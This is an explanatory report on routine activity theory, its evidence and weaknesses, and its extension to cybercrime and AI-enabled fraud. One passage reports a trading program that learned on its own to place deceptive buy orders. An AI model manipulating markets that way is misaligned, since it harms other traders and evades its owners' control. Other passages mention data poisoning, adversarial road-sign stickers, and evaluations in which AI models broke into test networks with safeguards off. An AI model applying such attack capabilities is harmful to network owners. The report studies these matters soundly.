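# Routine activity theory and AI-enabled crime

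## The theory and the crime figures behind it

Routine activity theory, which the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, holds that a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. Cohen and Felson studied how everyday life (work, school, shopping, travel) creates opportunities for offenders, whereas most criminologists study why some people turn to crime. Police forces and prevention agencies adopted the theory, largely in the form of a diagram called the crime triangle. Criminologists often turn to it when a new technology changes crime, and artificial intelligence is the latest such technology. How useful the theory is for AI-enabled crime depends partly on how sound it was to begin with.

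Routine activity theory began as an attempt to explain why crime in the United States rose steeply in the decades after the Second World War while most of the conditions that sociologists blamed for crime improved. A national commission on violence had pointed this out in 1969. The share of Black city residents who had finished high school rose from 43% in 1960 to 61% in 1968, and over roughly the same years the number of city dwellers below the poverty line fell from 11.3 million to 8.3 million. Yet between 1960 and 1975 the reported robbery rate rose by 263% and the burglary rate by 200%, when both should have fallen if poverty and poor prospects drive people to steal.

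In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), Cohen and Felson argued that the improvements themselves had made crime easier, so crime could rise without any increase in the number of thieves. More women took paid jobs, more people lived alone, more students left home for college, and houses filled up with light, expensive goods.

### The three elements

A likely offender is anyone able and disposed to commit the act (the 1979 paper also uses the term "motivated offender"). A suitable target is a person or thing that is worth attacking and can be reached. A capable guardian is a person or device that protects the target and can prevent or interrupt the crime. Guardians are seldom police officers. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) give the examples of a housewife, a doorman, a neighbour and a co-worker. These people guard things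 by being nearby, often without meaning to. Felson and Clarke also prefer "target" to "victim", because the owner of a stolen television is usually absent during the burglary.

The original theory covered only crimes in which an offender physically takes or damages a person or an object. It excluded fraud committed at a distance, and criminologists still dispute whether the offender and target must be in the same place for the theory to apply.

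Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given. They did not deny that people differ in their inclination to crime, or that the reasons matter, but they set that question aside to find out how much of the trend the other two elements could explain. If opportunities alone could have raised the crime rate, the rise is poor evidence that there were more criminals. Felson and Clarke also give the practical reason that research on why individuals offend has settled little, whereas anyone can observe a setting and change it. But they also say that a shop that makes stealing easy draws more people into shoplifting as well as helping existing thieves. Opportunity can therefore add to the supply of offenders, so taking that supply as given is a simplification.

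A hypothetical town has 1,000 homes and ten burglars, whose number and motivation stay the same over the years. At first, 200 homes are empty at midday. Later, more couples both go out to work and 400 are empty, which doubles the burglars' opportunities. If each burglar tries one home at random every day and burgles it if it is empty, the town can expect two burglaries a day in the first period (10 × 200/1,000) and four in the second. But this increase depends on how burglars search. A burglar who walks until he finds an empty house, robs it and goes home commits one burglary a day in either period, though his walk is shorter in the second.

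### The household activity ratio

To test the idea on the whole country, Cohen and Felson needed a yearly measure of how far American life had moved out of the home. They built one from labour and census statistics:

household activity ratio = (married women in the labour force with a husband present + households without a married couple) ÷ all households

A country with 100 households, 24 such working wives and 26 households without a married couple would have a ratio of 0.50. Homes with a working wife are more likely to be empty during the day. Households without a married couple include many people living alone, who spend more time out among strangers. These households also own more goods per person, since people who live apart each need a television.

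Cohen and Felson then compared the ratio with official rates for five offences from 1947 to 1974: homicide, forcible rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary. They controlled for unemployment and for the share of the population aged 15 to 24, the ages at which offending is common. They found a positive and statistically significant relationship for all five offences. The relationship held when they modelled the year-to-year change in the crime rate and when they included the previous year's rate in the equation. Dropping unemployment or changing the age band did not alter the conclusion.

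The paper also presents simpler evidence, some of it more persuasive than the regressions. The proportion of homes with nobody in at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Over roughly the same period, the share of all burglaries that were daytime break-ins at homes doubled. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. For every $100 that Americans spent on electronic appliances in 1975, thieves stole $6.82 worth, compared with 12 cents' worth for every $100 spent on furniture and other household durables.

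A national series of 28 annual figures cannot prove very much. Many things rose in post-war America, and two rising series will often correlate whether or not one causes the other. Using yearly changes reduces this problem but does not remove it. The series also has no data on individual households, so it cannot show that burglars entered the homes with working wives. Official rates depend on what victims report and what the police record. The ratio also combines two mechanisms, fewer guardians and more things to steal, which a critic would want to examine separately. Felson and Clarke later reported that the best predictor of annual burglary rates was the weight of the smallest television on sale each year. But televisions were getting lighter in the same years that more homes were being left empty, and a national trend cannot show which mattered more.

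All five offences moved with the ratio, which is also awkward for the theory, because empty homes should matter much more for burglary than for homicide, which often happens indoors between people who know each other. Life among strangers may raise every kind of risk, but the ratio may equally have reflected something else that changed in those years. The shift towards daytime burglary is better evidence, because a general rise in lawlessness would not explain it. Later trends also complicate the theory, since American burglary rates peaked around 1980 and then fell for decades, while married women's employment kept rising until the late 1990s. Defenders of the theory can point to better locks and to cheap electronics that are no longer worth stealing. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the link between the household ratio and crime rates was never a general law.

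### Suitable targets and the crime triangle

Felson came to describe a target's suitability by four attributes, abbreviated as VIVA: value, inertia, visibility and access. Each is defined from the offender's point of view. Value is what the target is worth to the offender. In an example from Felson and Clarke, thieves take a current hit from a record shop sooner than a Beethoven disc at about the same price. Inertia is weight, or anything else that makes the target hard to move; KPU's *Environmental Criminology*, a textbook chapter, extends it to a person's height and strength. Visibility is exposure to offenders, as when someone leaves valuables by a window. Access is how easily an offender can get to the target, which depends on street layout or on how close the goods are to the door.

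The traits that make a product a target for theft change over its life. Felson and Clarke write that early computers were safe because they were heavy and interested few people. Thefts rose sharply once computers became lighter and more people bought them, and Felson and Clarke expected thefts to fall again when nearly everybody had one.

The crime triangle developed from these elements in stages. In the simplest version, the three sides are offender, target and missing guardian. In the next version, they are offender, target and place. Police know this version as the problem analysis triangle, and the POP Center, a resource on problem-oriented policing, traces it to the routine activity approach. Place has its own side because crime clusters at some addresses, with different offenders and different victims each time.

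The guardian has moved to a second, outer triangle, which pairs each side of the inner triangle (target, offender and place) with someone who can exert control over it. The guardian protects the target. The handler, such as a parent or a probation officer, has enough influence over the offender to restrain them. The place manager, such as a landlord, a publican or a bus driver, controls the setting. *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps*, Clarke and Eck's manual for the US Justice Department, has the double triangle on its cover.

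Suppose a teenager steals a jacket from a shop. His mother could have been the handler if she had been there or if he had thought she would find out. The assistant near the rack was a potential guardian. The owner was the place manager, who decided to hang the jackets by the exit and hire one assistant for two floors. One person can fill both roles, as when the owner of a small shop is also the assistant. The scheme is useful because it helps investigators consider people who were nowhere near the theft.

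### Prevention and displacement

If the setting helps to cause crime, changing the setting should reduce it. Situational crime prevention, which Clarke helped to develop at the Home Office, is based on this idea. It aims to increase the effort and risks of offending, reduce its rewards and remove excuses for it. Felson and Clarke list sixteen techniques under these four aims, including steering locks, baggage screening and litter bins.

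The standing objection to reducing opportunities for crime is displacement, in which a blocked offender tries another place or time, picks an easier victim, changes method or takes up another kind of crime. Displacement matters to the theory as well as to whether prevention schemes are worth funding. As Clarke explained in a later paper, if opportunity only determined when and where a crime happened, removing it would merely move the crime. If opportunity is a cause of crime, removing it should reduce crime overall.

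The evidence that Felson and Clarke assembled favours the second view. A review for the Dutch Ministry of Justice covered 55 studies that looked for displacement. Twenty-two found none, and the other 33 found some, but always less than the crime prevented. The most striking case is from Germany, which introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without a helmet in 1980. The fines made thieves without helmets easy to spot, and motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 that year to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 6,100. Even if all of these were displaced from motorcycles, they would account for only about 6% of the fall. Bicycle thefts were lower at the end of the period than at the start.

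Displacement does sometimes occur. When new cars in Britain got steering locks from 1971, thieves turned to older cars without them, which were easy to find. Researchers can also count displaced crime only where they think to look for it, so they would miss a thief who took up a very different crime far away. Felson and Clarke expect displacement whenever offenders gain more than they lose by switching. Few car thieves in the 1970s could easily move to another country or another kind of crime, so the low displacement rates in these studies partly reflect which crimes were studied.

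### The charge of circularity

Critics have long complained that the theory cannot be proved wrong. If a burglar breaks into a house while the owner is asleep upstairs, the theorist concludes that the owner was not a capable guardian, but would have counted the same sleeping owner as capable if the burglar had run off. On this reading, "no capable guardian was present" means little more than "a crime occurred", and the theory describes successful crimes without explaining them.

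The objection is right about one way of using the theory. Felson and Clarke come close to inviting it when they argue that opportunity is a "root cause" because no crime can happen without it. No crime can happen without oxygen either. A necessary condition is interesting only when it varies and the amount of crime varies with it.

Researchers can answer this objection by measuring guardianship before any crime occurs. They can record whether anyone is at home at noon, whether a car park has an attendant or how many staff are on a shop floor, and then see where crimes happen, so the prediction can be proved wrong. Whatever its other faults, the household activity ratio meets this requirement because Cohen and Felson computed it without using crime figures.

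A case at the University of Surrey shows that the problem does not go away entirely. The university put a camera on a mast to watch its car parks, and thefts and vandalism fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after. Buildings blocked the camera's view of one car park, yet incidents there fell just as much. Felson and Clarke suggest that thieves knew about the camera but not its blind spot. There was no comparison site off campus, so a general decline is also possible. If Felson and Clarke are right, that car park was protected by the thieves' mistaken belief that the camera covered it. Such beliefs are much harder to measure in advance than cameras, and inferring them from the absence of theft makes the explanation circular again.

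### Where AI can stand

The triangle dates from a time when offenders were people and targets were mostly people or their belongings. AI has no single fixed position in it, as a classification of AI crime by Hayward and Maas (2026) makes clear. *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, the Portuguese translation of their article written in 2020 and published in English in 2021, sorts crimes by the part AI plays, regardless of which law the act breaks. This report adds the positions on the triangle given below.

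In crimes with AI, usually called AI-enabled crimes, the offender is a person who uses an AI system as a tool, and AI changes what that person can do. In March 2019, criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone and obtained $243,000 from a British energy company's subsidiary. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, calls AI-enabled crime arguably the most common of the three kinds.

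In crimes against AI, the system is the target. An attacker may corrupt the data from which a system learns, or craft an input to fool it. Researchers have shown, for example, that stickers on road signs and road surfaces can make self-driving cars ignore speed limits or swerve into oncoming traffic. Hayward and Maas treat wrongs against an AI that has rights of its own as a separate, hypothetical matter.

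Crimes by AI are harder to fit into the theory. Hayward and Maas describe the AI in these crimes as an intermediary, and they worry that people will use it as a shield against liability. In one of their examples, an experimental trading program learned by trial and error that placing deceptive buy orders was profitable, without being instructed to manipulate the market. Cohen and Felson had no reason in 1979 to consider whether such a program would count as an offender in their theory or as a tool whose owner failed to watch it.

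Other writers divide the field differently. Maras (2026), in *AI Crime*, distinguishes crimes against the machine, using the machine and in the machine, while *The New Actor* (2025) presents AI as a fourth actor beside the perpetrator, the victim and the justice system. AI can also be a guardian on the triangle, a role that none of Hayward and Maas's three kinds of crime covers. They mention Panacea, a system that answers fraudulent emails, keeps the fraudster talking and tries to extract identifying clues.

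The case used to introduce crimes by AI involves several positions in the theory at once. A group of artists wrote a program, the Random Darknet Shopper, that bought a random item from a hidden part of the internet once a week. It bought a baseball cap with a concealed camera and ten ecstasy pills, among other things. Swiss police seized the computer and the goods, and three months later returned everything except the ecstasy. No person had chosen the pills, but the artists had built the program and set it to work, and they could have switched it off in any week. That makes them its handlers, if they were not the offenders themselves.

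## Surveys of online victims and the problem of place

Much AI-enabled crime reaches its victims over the internet, so routine activity theory can explain it only if the theory works for ordinary cybercrime. Criminologists have argued about whether it does since at least 2001, when Peter Grabosky described cybercrime as largely "old wine in new bottles", meaning familiar offences committed with new tools. Grabosky said routine activity theory was a suitable way to explain them.

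### Yar's objection

Yar (2005) made the first sustained reply in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, pointing out that the theory explains crime by how people and things are spread across places and times of day. Its account of burglary, for example, depends on homes standing empty at known hours within reach of burglars.

The internet lacks this order in both space and time. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, summarise the objection that virtual spaces are volatile and have no distance between them. A fraudster is as close to a victim on another continent as to one next door, so distance cannot explain why one loses money and the other does not. People are also online at every hour, so there is no equivalent of the empty house at midday. Without these regularities, the theory could still describe what a crime needs, but it would be less useful for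 predicting where and when crime will be common.

Yar concluded that the theory applied only in part to cybercrime, which he called "old wine in no bottles", or in bottles of "varying and fluid shape". According to Lam, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, he thought that likely offenders and capable guardians were much the same online as offline. Of the four marks of a suitable target, he thought that value carried over but that inertia, visibility and access changed. A stolen file weighs nothing, for example, and anyone in the world can find and reach a public web page.

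He also described the internet as a "force multiplier", because one person can reach thousands of others at once. In the hypothetical town where each burglar tried one home a day, a fraudster with a mailing list could try all 1,000 homes in one morning.

Lam and colleagues report that online witnesses rarely make offenders feel more at risk, so guardianship may have changed more than Yar suggested.

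### Networks, inboxes and cyber places

One reply is that a network can serve the same function as a place. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out in *Deviant Machines* that John Eck and Ronald Clarke had already allowed for "problems without places" in 2003. Eck and Clarke sorted police problems by type of behaviour and environment. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing later added cyberspace to their list of environments and noted that Eck and Clarke would call it a "systems" environment. The post is an older example of such a system. Someone who sends a letter bomb never goes near the victim, but the parcel has to pass through sorting offices where staff can scan it. A network therefore has points at which a guardian or a place manager can act.

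The other reply is that networked devices bring offender and victim together even when the two are active at different times, as Reyns and colleagues argued in 2011 in work cited by Miró-Llinares and Moneva. According to *Cyberharassment Victimization on Three Continents*, Felson similarly argued that an offender can leave a threat for the victim to find the next time they check their email. Delay can even create more opportunities, since a fraudulent page stays up while its author is offline.

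This second reply is open to a new form of the circularity charge. If opening an email counts as a meeting, every successful email fraud includes a meeting by definition, and the requirement of a meeting rules nothing out.

Miró-Llinares and Moneva offer a way round this with the "cyber place", a particular site or service where people can act without being physically there. Cyber places differ in how users interact (live or through stored messages), how much natural surveillance they allow (whether access is open, how heavy the traffic is) and what people mainly do there. Researchers can record these features before any crime occurs. They could predict, for instance, that a busy public forum will have less fraud per user than a closed one, and then test this. But many of the studies that Miró-Llinares and Moneva cite show only that crime occurs on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube, and large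 platforms would have a lot of crime even if their features made no difference.

### The Dutch victim survey

Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, later tested the theory on survey answers from 9,161 people in the Netherlands. They looked at six offences: hacking, malware infection, identity fraud, consumer fraud, stalking and threats. Leukfeldt (2015), in *Comparing victims of phishing and malware attacks*, used the same 2011 survey and described its questions in detail.

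| Element | How the survey measured it | Effect across the six offences |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Income, savings and other assets, from official records | Almost none |
| Visibility | How often people went online and what they did there | Clear |
| Access | Operating system and web browser | Varied by offence |
| Personal guardianship | Computer knowledge and awareness of risk | Varied by offence |
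| Technical guardianship | An up-to-date virus scanner | Almost none |

The labels are less firm than they appear in the table. In his 2015 paper, Leukfeldt counted virus scanners, knowledge and risk awareness as part of access, reasoning that protected people are harder to reach. A scanner can reasonably be classed as either access or guardianship, so researchers have some freedom in deciding which part of the theory a result supports.

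About 17% of internet users in the survey had noticed malware on their computer in the previous twelve months. With other factors held constant, Windows users' odds of reporting it were about 2.5 times those of other users. Leukfeldt attributes this to criminals writing malware for the system with the most users. Each step up a four-point scale of online shopping raised the odds by almost half, and browsing, downloading and gaming also raised them. Yet all the variables together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in who reported malware.

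Visibility probably does not explain these results. Using chat rooms, social networks or Twitter, where strangers can most easily notice a person, made no clear difference. Visiting specific websites did, although Leukfeldt had classed it as a low-visibility activity. Criminals had recently infected advertisements on popular, legitimate sites, and people who browse a lot will come across more of these advertisements. The pattern fits contact with infected sites better than criminals noticing particular people. This partly supports the idea of cyber places, and Leukfeldt concludes that the owners of popular websites should protect their visitors. In the terms of the crime triangle, those owners are place managers.

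Leukfeldt also compared malware with phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organization to obtain personal information. Almost nothing predicted who lost money to phishing, and he concluded that everyone is at risk. This is plausible because phishers often send the same message to as many people as possible. But only 53 respondents had lost money this way, and the analysis included about thirty variables. The margin of error is so wide that using Windows could have cut the odds of being a phishing victim to a quarter or tripled them. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one he found for malware.

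Lemieux and Abouzeid write that Leukfeldt and Yar "partly vindicated" the use of the theory on networks. That is fair for the theory's separate elements, but the survey did not record where or when victims encountered offenders, so it could not test Yar's original objection, which was about that encounter.

### Protection bought after the attack

The finding that virus scanners make almost no difference needs particular care, because respondents reported attacks from the past year but described the protection they had when they answered. Some may have installed a scanner because they had just had malware.

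Suppose 500 people have a scanner at the start of the year and 500 do not, and that scanners halve the risk of infection. Malware infects 50 of the protected people and 100 of the others. Sixty of those 100 victims then install a scanner. A survey at the end of the year finds 110 victims among the 560 people with scanners (20%) and 40 among the 440 without (9%), so scanners would appear to double the risk.

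Scanners also find malware that users would otherwise miss, and the Dutch survey counted only infections that people had noticed. Both problems make protection look less effective than it is. Measures of knowledge and wariness have the same timing problem, since being attacked can teach people about the risks.

Researchers could solve the timing problem by questioning the same people twice, recording their protection in the first round and any attacks in the second. Leukfeldt suggests examining users' computers and internet providers' activity logs, which would also reveal unnoticed infections.

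A survey of individuals also leaves out guardians the victim never sees, such as a bank employee who blocks a suspicious payment. Williams (2016), in *Guardians Upon High*, addressed part of this problem with survey data on online identity theft from across Europe. He found that national measures, such as a cyber security strategy, changed how much people's own protections mattered. Surveys in a single country cannot detect this because all respondents live under the same national policy.

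### Asking victims about AI

Recent studies of online victims still mostly apply the theory to cybercrime in general. In *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization*, Huber, Pospisil and colleagues (2025) used a representative Austrian survey and found that levels of guardianship differed between victims of financial, data and personal cybercrime. Each of those categories can include crimes committed with or without AI. Lam and colleagues held 23 focus groups with 142 people aged 55 or over in Hong Kong in 2023. Participants often described callers who impersonated close relatives, a fraud that voice cloning could make more convincing. Focus groups can show how such frauds work, but they cannot measure whether guardianship lowers the risk.

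None of this evidence tests the theory on AI-assisted fraud or deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio that imitate a real person). Such a test would be difficult to design because victims seldom know whether AI was involved. For example, someone who receives a well-written phishing email cannot tell whether a language model wrote it. Researchers could instead ask about something victims can observe, such as a call in the voice of a relative who turned out not to have made it. If they also recorded beforehand how much of each person's voice was publicly available, they could test visibility properly.

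The Dutch finding on value may not hold for AI-enabled fraud either. Phishers who send everyone the same message don't need to know who is rich. If AI makes it easy to research each victim and write to them individually, choosing wealthy victims could become worthwhile, and income might then predict who loses money.

### Two proposals for AI

Some writers have extended the theory to AI by argument. In *Applying the Routine Activities Theory to Cybercrime*, the South African legal scholar Mabunda (2024) proposes a "cyber-capable guardian" based on machine learning. The proposal covers only technical offences, usually committed with malicious software, and leaves out stalking, blackmail and other crimes that depend more on human contact. Mabunda argues that in technical offences a guardian has to operate in cyberspace because offender and target meet there. It must also adapt to new threats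 faster than people can, so Mabunda concludes that it must be a machine.

This machine would learn from large datasets, including some held by internet providers. A 2020 law provides for an official contact point for cybercrime in South Africa, and Mabunda wants this body to build and run the machine as an independent agency set up like a private company. Mabunda argues that telling people to protect themselves is no substitute, since high walls and burglar alarms have not made the police unnecessary.

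Spam filters already show that machine learning can do part of this job. But the fact that a crime happens in cyberspace is a weak reason to conclude that the guardian must be a machine. Mabunda counts phishing as a technical offence, yet Leukfeldt describes a Dutch gang that emailed victims, then phoned them posing as bank staff to get the codes needed to move their money. A program watching network traffic could miss that call, whereas a relative in the room might interrupt it. Mabunda acknowledges that bad data would produce bad decisions and that collecting so much data threatens privacy. The article is a legal argument and includes no test of such a guardian, nor any estimate of how many crimes it would stop or how often it would block innocent activity.

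Tezcan (2025) also considers the offender's side in *Rutin Aktivite Teorisi (RAT) Bağlamında Yapay Zekâ ve Suç*, a literature review in the Turkish social science journal TOBİDER. Tezcan argues that AI is changing the nature of crime because offender and victim no longer need to share a time and place, but the review does not test this claim. Tezcan searched databases in Turkish and English and found few studies of how well routine activity theory explains AI crime.

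Offenders and victims could act at a distance and at different times long before AI, as Yar's objection shows. Tezcan's examples also fit the claim poorly. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong received an emailed request for a secret payment. He suspected phishing, but paid out $25.6 million after a video call with what appeared to be the company's finance director and other colleagues. In a 2025 case, a software firm in Ankara spent months in Zoom meetings with a fake client, delivered the software and never received its fee of five million lira. Video calls happen at a particular time, and a Zoom meeting is a cyber place in Miró-Llinares and Moneva's sense.

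Routine activity theory suggests a different reading of the Hong Kong case, in which a real colleague on the call could have acted as a guardian by questioning the payment. The fraudsters instead supplied fake colleagues, whose presence helped persuade the worker that the request was genuine.

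## Forecasts of AI crime and the record of misuse

Researchers forecast AI-enabled crime before there was much of it to study. Two early forecasts, a literature review and an expert workshop, are detailed enough to compare with the crimes discovered later. Neither used routine activity theory, so matching their findings to the theory's elements requires interpretation.

### A literature search in 2017

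For *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), King, Aggarwal and colleagues searched five academic databases in October 2017. A general search for AI and crime returned mostly work on how AI could help the police. King and colleagues then searched for each area of crime listed in *Archbold*, a standard handbook for British criminal lawyers. Nine areas, including firearms and money laundering, produced nothing significant. The other five were financial crime, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* included only crimes that were plausible with existing technology and in which AI was an essential factor.

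They drew four general threats from this literature. "Emergence" means that a system acts in more sophisticated ways than its designers expected. "Liability" is the problem that most serious crimes require both a voluntary act and a guilty mind, but with AI a person may have the intention while a machine carries out the act. "Monitoring" is the difficulty of tracing AI systems to their users, keeping up with their speed and following them from one system to another. "Psychology" refers to AI manipulating people or making them more inclined to commit crimes.

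The monitoring threat that King and colleagues describe can be read as weak guardianship, though they neither name routine activity theory nor cite Cohen and Felson. Criminals could run fake social media accounts for far less than a network would have to pay people to find them. Automated detectors cost less than people, but their developers trained and tested them on known bots, so nobody could tell how many subtler bots went undetected.

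The theory also distinguishes guardians from place managers. King and colleagues describe experiments in which copying someone's profile from one social network to another fooled more people than copying it within the same network, where two accounts in one name looked suspicious. Each network manages its own site, and cloning a profile across networks takes advantage of the gap between them. More moderators on either site would not close that gap, but King and colleagues discuss a scheme that might, in which Twitter would tell Facebook about a new profile and Facebook would ask the user whether it was genuine.

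The liability threat mainly affects the offender's risk. Between 2000 and 2016, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases against smugglers who used crewed submarines, and the average sentence was ten years. An unmanned submarine has no crew to arrest. The psychology threat affects both targets and offenders. Winning a victim's trust makes a target easier to reach, while making a user more inclined to offend adds to the supply of offenders, which Cohen and Felson took as given.

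### A ranking by experts

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reports on a two-day workshop in February 2019. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 from companies. Nearly all worked in Britain. They considered crimes that might occur over the following 15 years, including acts that were not yet illegal. The paper gives the number of threat categories as eighteen but describes twenty.

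Small groups rated each crime for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. Profit meant the achievement of any criminal aim, including terror. The groups placed the crimes on a grid with few spaces at the extremes, so they had to compare crimes and could not rate everything as severe. The authors then combined the ratings:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

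A crime therefore ranked high only if it was both likely to succeed and serious. For example, a hypothetical crime scoring 3 on the first sum and −1 on the second would get −1, the lower of the two.

Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first. The other five crimes in the top group were the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. "Burglar bots", small robots that enter through a letterbox to fetch keys, ranked low because they enable only small local crimes and a cage over the letterbox would stop them.

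Caldwell and colleagues do not mention routine activity theory or cite Cohen and Felson. The closest link is a University College London press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), which urged policy makers to act before new "crime harvests" occur. Criminologists use that term for the surge in crime when a poorly protected product reaches the market.

Three of the four ratings roughly match parts of routine activity theory. Profit resembles the value of a target, achievability combines the offender's ability with access to the target, and difficulty of defeat reflects how little guardians and place managers can do to stop the crime. Harm has no match because the theory explains whether a crime happens but not how much damage it does.

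This comparison also suggests that the formula should treat profit as making a crime more likely. Caldwell and colleagues add profit to harm as a measure of impact, but in routine activity theory a valuable target attracts offenders. Participants rated tailored phishing high on everything except harm, which they rated only slightly above average. The theory would predict that tailored phishing becomes very common, wherever it ranks by severity.

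### What the fraud figures count

The largest set of figures comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report is the first to count AI-related complaints, so there are no earlier figures to compare. The FBI received 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The table gives some of the larger categories and the forecast crimes they most resemble.

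| FBI category | Related forecast | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints in the category | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | Impersonation | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | Large-scale blackmail | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | Tailored phishing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | Impersonation | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
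| Business email compromise | Impersonation | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |

Impersonation was a good choice for first place, since it is used in several of these frauds. In investment scams, for instance, criminals use synthetic videos of celebrities and chief executives. But neither forecast gave investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, its own category. King and colleagues also doubted that software could manipulate individuals over long periods, because chatbots were so limited in 2017. The FBI now describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of different conversations with prospective investors.

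These figures depend largely on what victims report. Victims seldom know whether AI was involved, so 803 phishing complaints is probably far too few. But a person cheated by a fake "AI trading robot" might mention AI even if the fraudsters never used any. AI-related investment losses are much smaller than the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and the FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The gap would look the same, however, if most of those frauds had not involved AI.

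The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. The difference comes mostly from investment fraud, which causes large losses and makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

Many victims never complain to the FBI. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, the same multiple as in the federation's estimate for all online crime. The federation therefore appears to have assumed that victims of AI-enabled fraud report their losses as often as other victims do, and its estimate provides no separate evidence about AI.

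Other records are less systematic. Maras writes that countries have no shared definitions of AI crime or standard ways of recording it, so researchers have to rely on criminal cases, official press releases and news stories. AI companies also publish accounts of misuse, but each company chooses which cases to include from those it has detected on its own service. These accounts cannot cover models that criminals run themselves. Maras gives the example of Xanthorox, reportedly a model built for cybercrime and hosted on its developer's private servers.

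The crime triangle has no side for whoever supplies an offender's tools. A company that runs a chatbot can control a criminal's tool by closing the account, but this does not protect any particular target or control the place where offender and victim meet. Situational crime prevention does allow for this kind of control, since restricting tools is one way to make offending harder.

Neither forecast included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. King and colleagues covered sexual offences, but the literature they found was about robots and chatbots. In 2025 police from 19 countries took part in Operation Cumberland, which, according to Maras, led to arrests of people linked to an online platform for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

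### Two video calls from a fake boss

In *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published by the UN crime institute UNICRI, the security researcher Janus discusses the Hong Kong video-call fraud alongside a failed attempt to defraud the advertising company WPP. WPP executives joined what appeared to be a video meeting with their chief executive, who asked them to transfer a large sum. They realised that the chief executive was a deepfake and did not pay.

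In both cases, the offenders imitated senior staff on a live call. Their target was the company's money, which they could reach only through employees with the power to send it. Janus notes that a person with a large online presence is easier to imitate well. This complicates the idea of a visible target, because the visible person was the executive being imitated, while the company lost the money.

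The employees were the potential guardians. The fraudsters filled the role of place manager for the meeting, since they set it up and controlled who appeared in it. But the company still controlled the payment process, and a rule that staff must confirm any unusual transfer by calling a known number could have stopped the fraud however good the deepfake was.

The outcomes alone cannot show that the WPP staff were more capable guardians than the Hong Kong worker. Janus does not describe how the WPP staff recognised the fake or what checks the Hong Kong company required. Researchers could instead record which companies require a second approval for large payments and compare their losses over time.

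Two cases are also too few to show how often such frauds succeed. Janus works for HiddenLayer, a company that secures AI systems, and took both examples from press reports. Failed attempts to impersonate an executive seldom make the news, so press reports probably exaggerate the success rate.

### Volume and the burden on guardians

Janus argues that AI lets crime grow without a matching increase in resources, and that even the best spam filters will struggle against millions of targeted emails. The effect on guardians can be worked out with a simple formula:

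victims = contacts × share susceptible × share not blocked

Suppose a fraudster contacts 10,000 people, 1% of whom would fall for the message if it reached them. If filters or other guardians block 90% of attempts, 10 of those 100 susceptible people become victims. If AI lets the fraudster contact 100,000 people, 1,000 are susceptible, and guardians must block 99% of attempts to keep the number of victims at 10. King and colleagues cite an experiment in which personalised phishing was four times as successful as generic phishing. If personalisation raised the susceptible share to 4%, guardians would have to block 99.75%.

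The difficulty depends on the guardian. A filter can check ten times as many emails at little extra cost, although it works less well when every message is worded differently. A bank clerk who rings customers about suspicious payments cannot make ten times as many calls, so a rise in volume should strain human guardians more than automated ones. The formula also overstates the danger if the extra messages go to the same people, since someone who has ignored nine messages may well ignore the tenth.

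The FBI's totals show no sudden jump so far. Reported losses rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. Cryptocurrency prices and people's willingness to report also affect these totals, and better guardianship may have offset a rise in attempts. But the figures are hard to reconcile with Janus's claim that AI has already transformed the scale of cybercrime.

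### What an attack costs

AI can make crime easier not only by sending more messages but also by doing work that used to require a skilled hacker. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that the model Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small, weakly defended test network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better secured network in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

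The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These costs are very low for an attack on a company network, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

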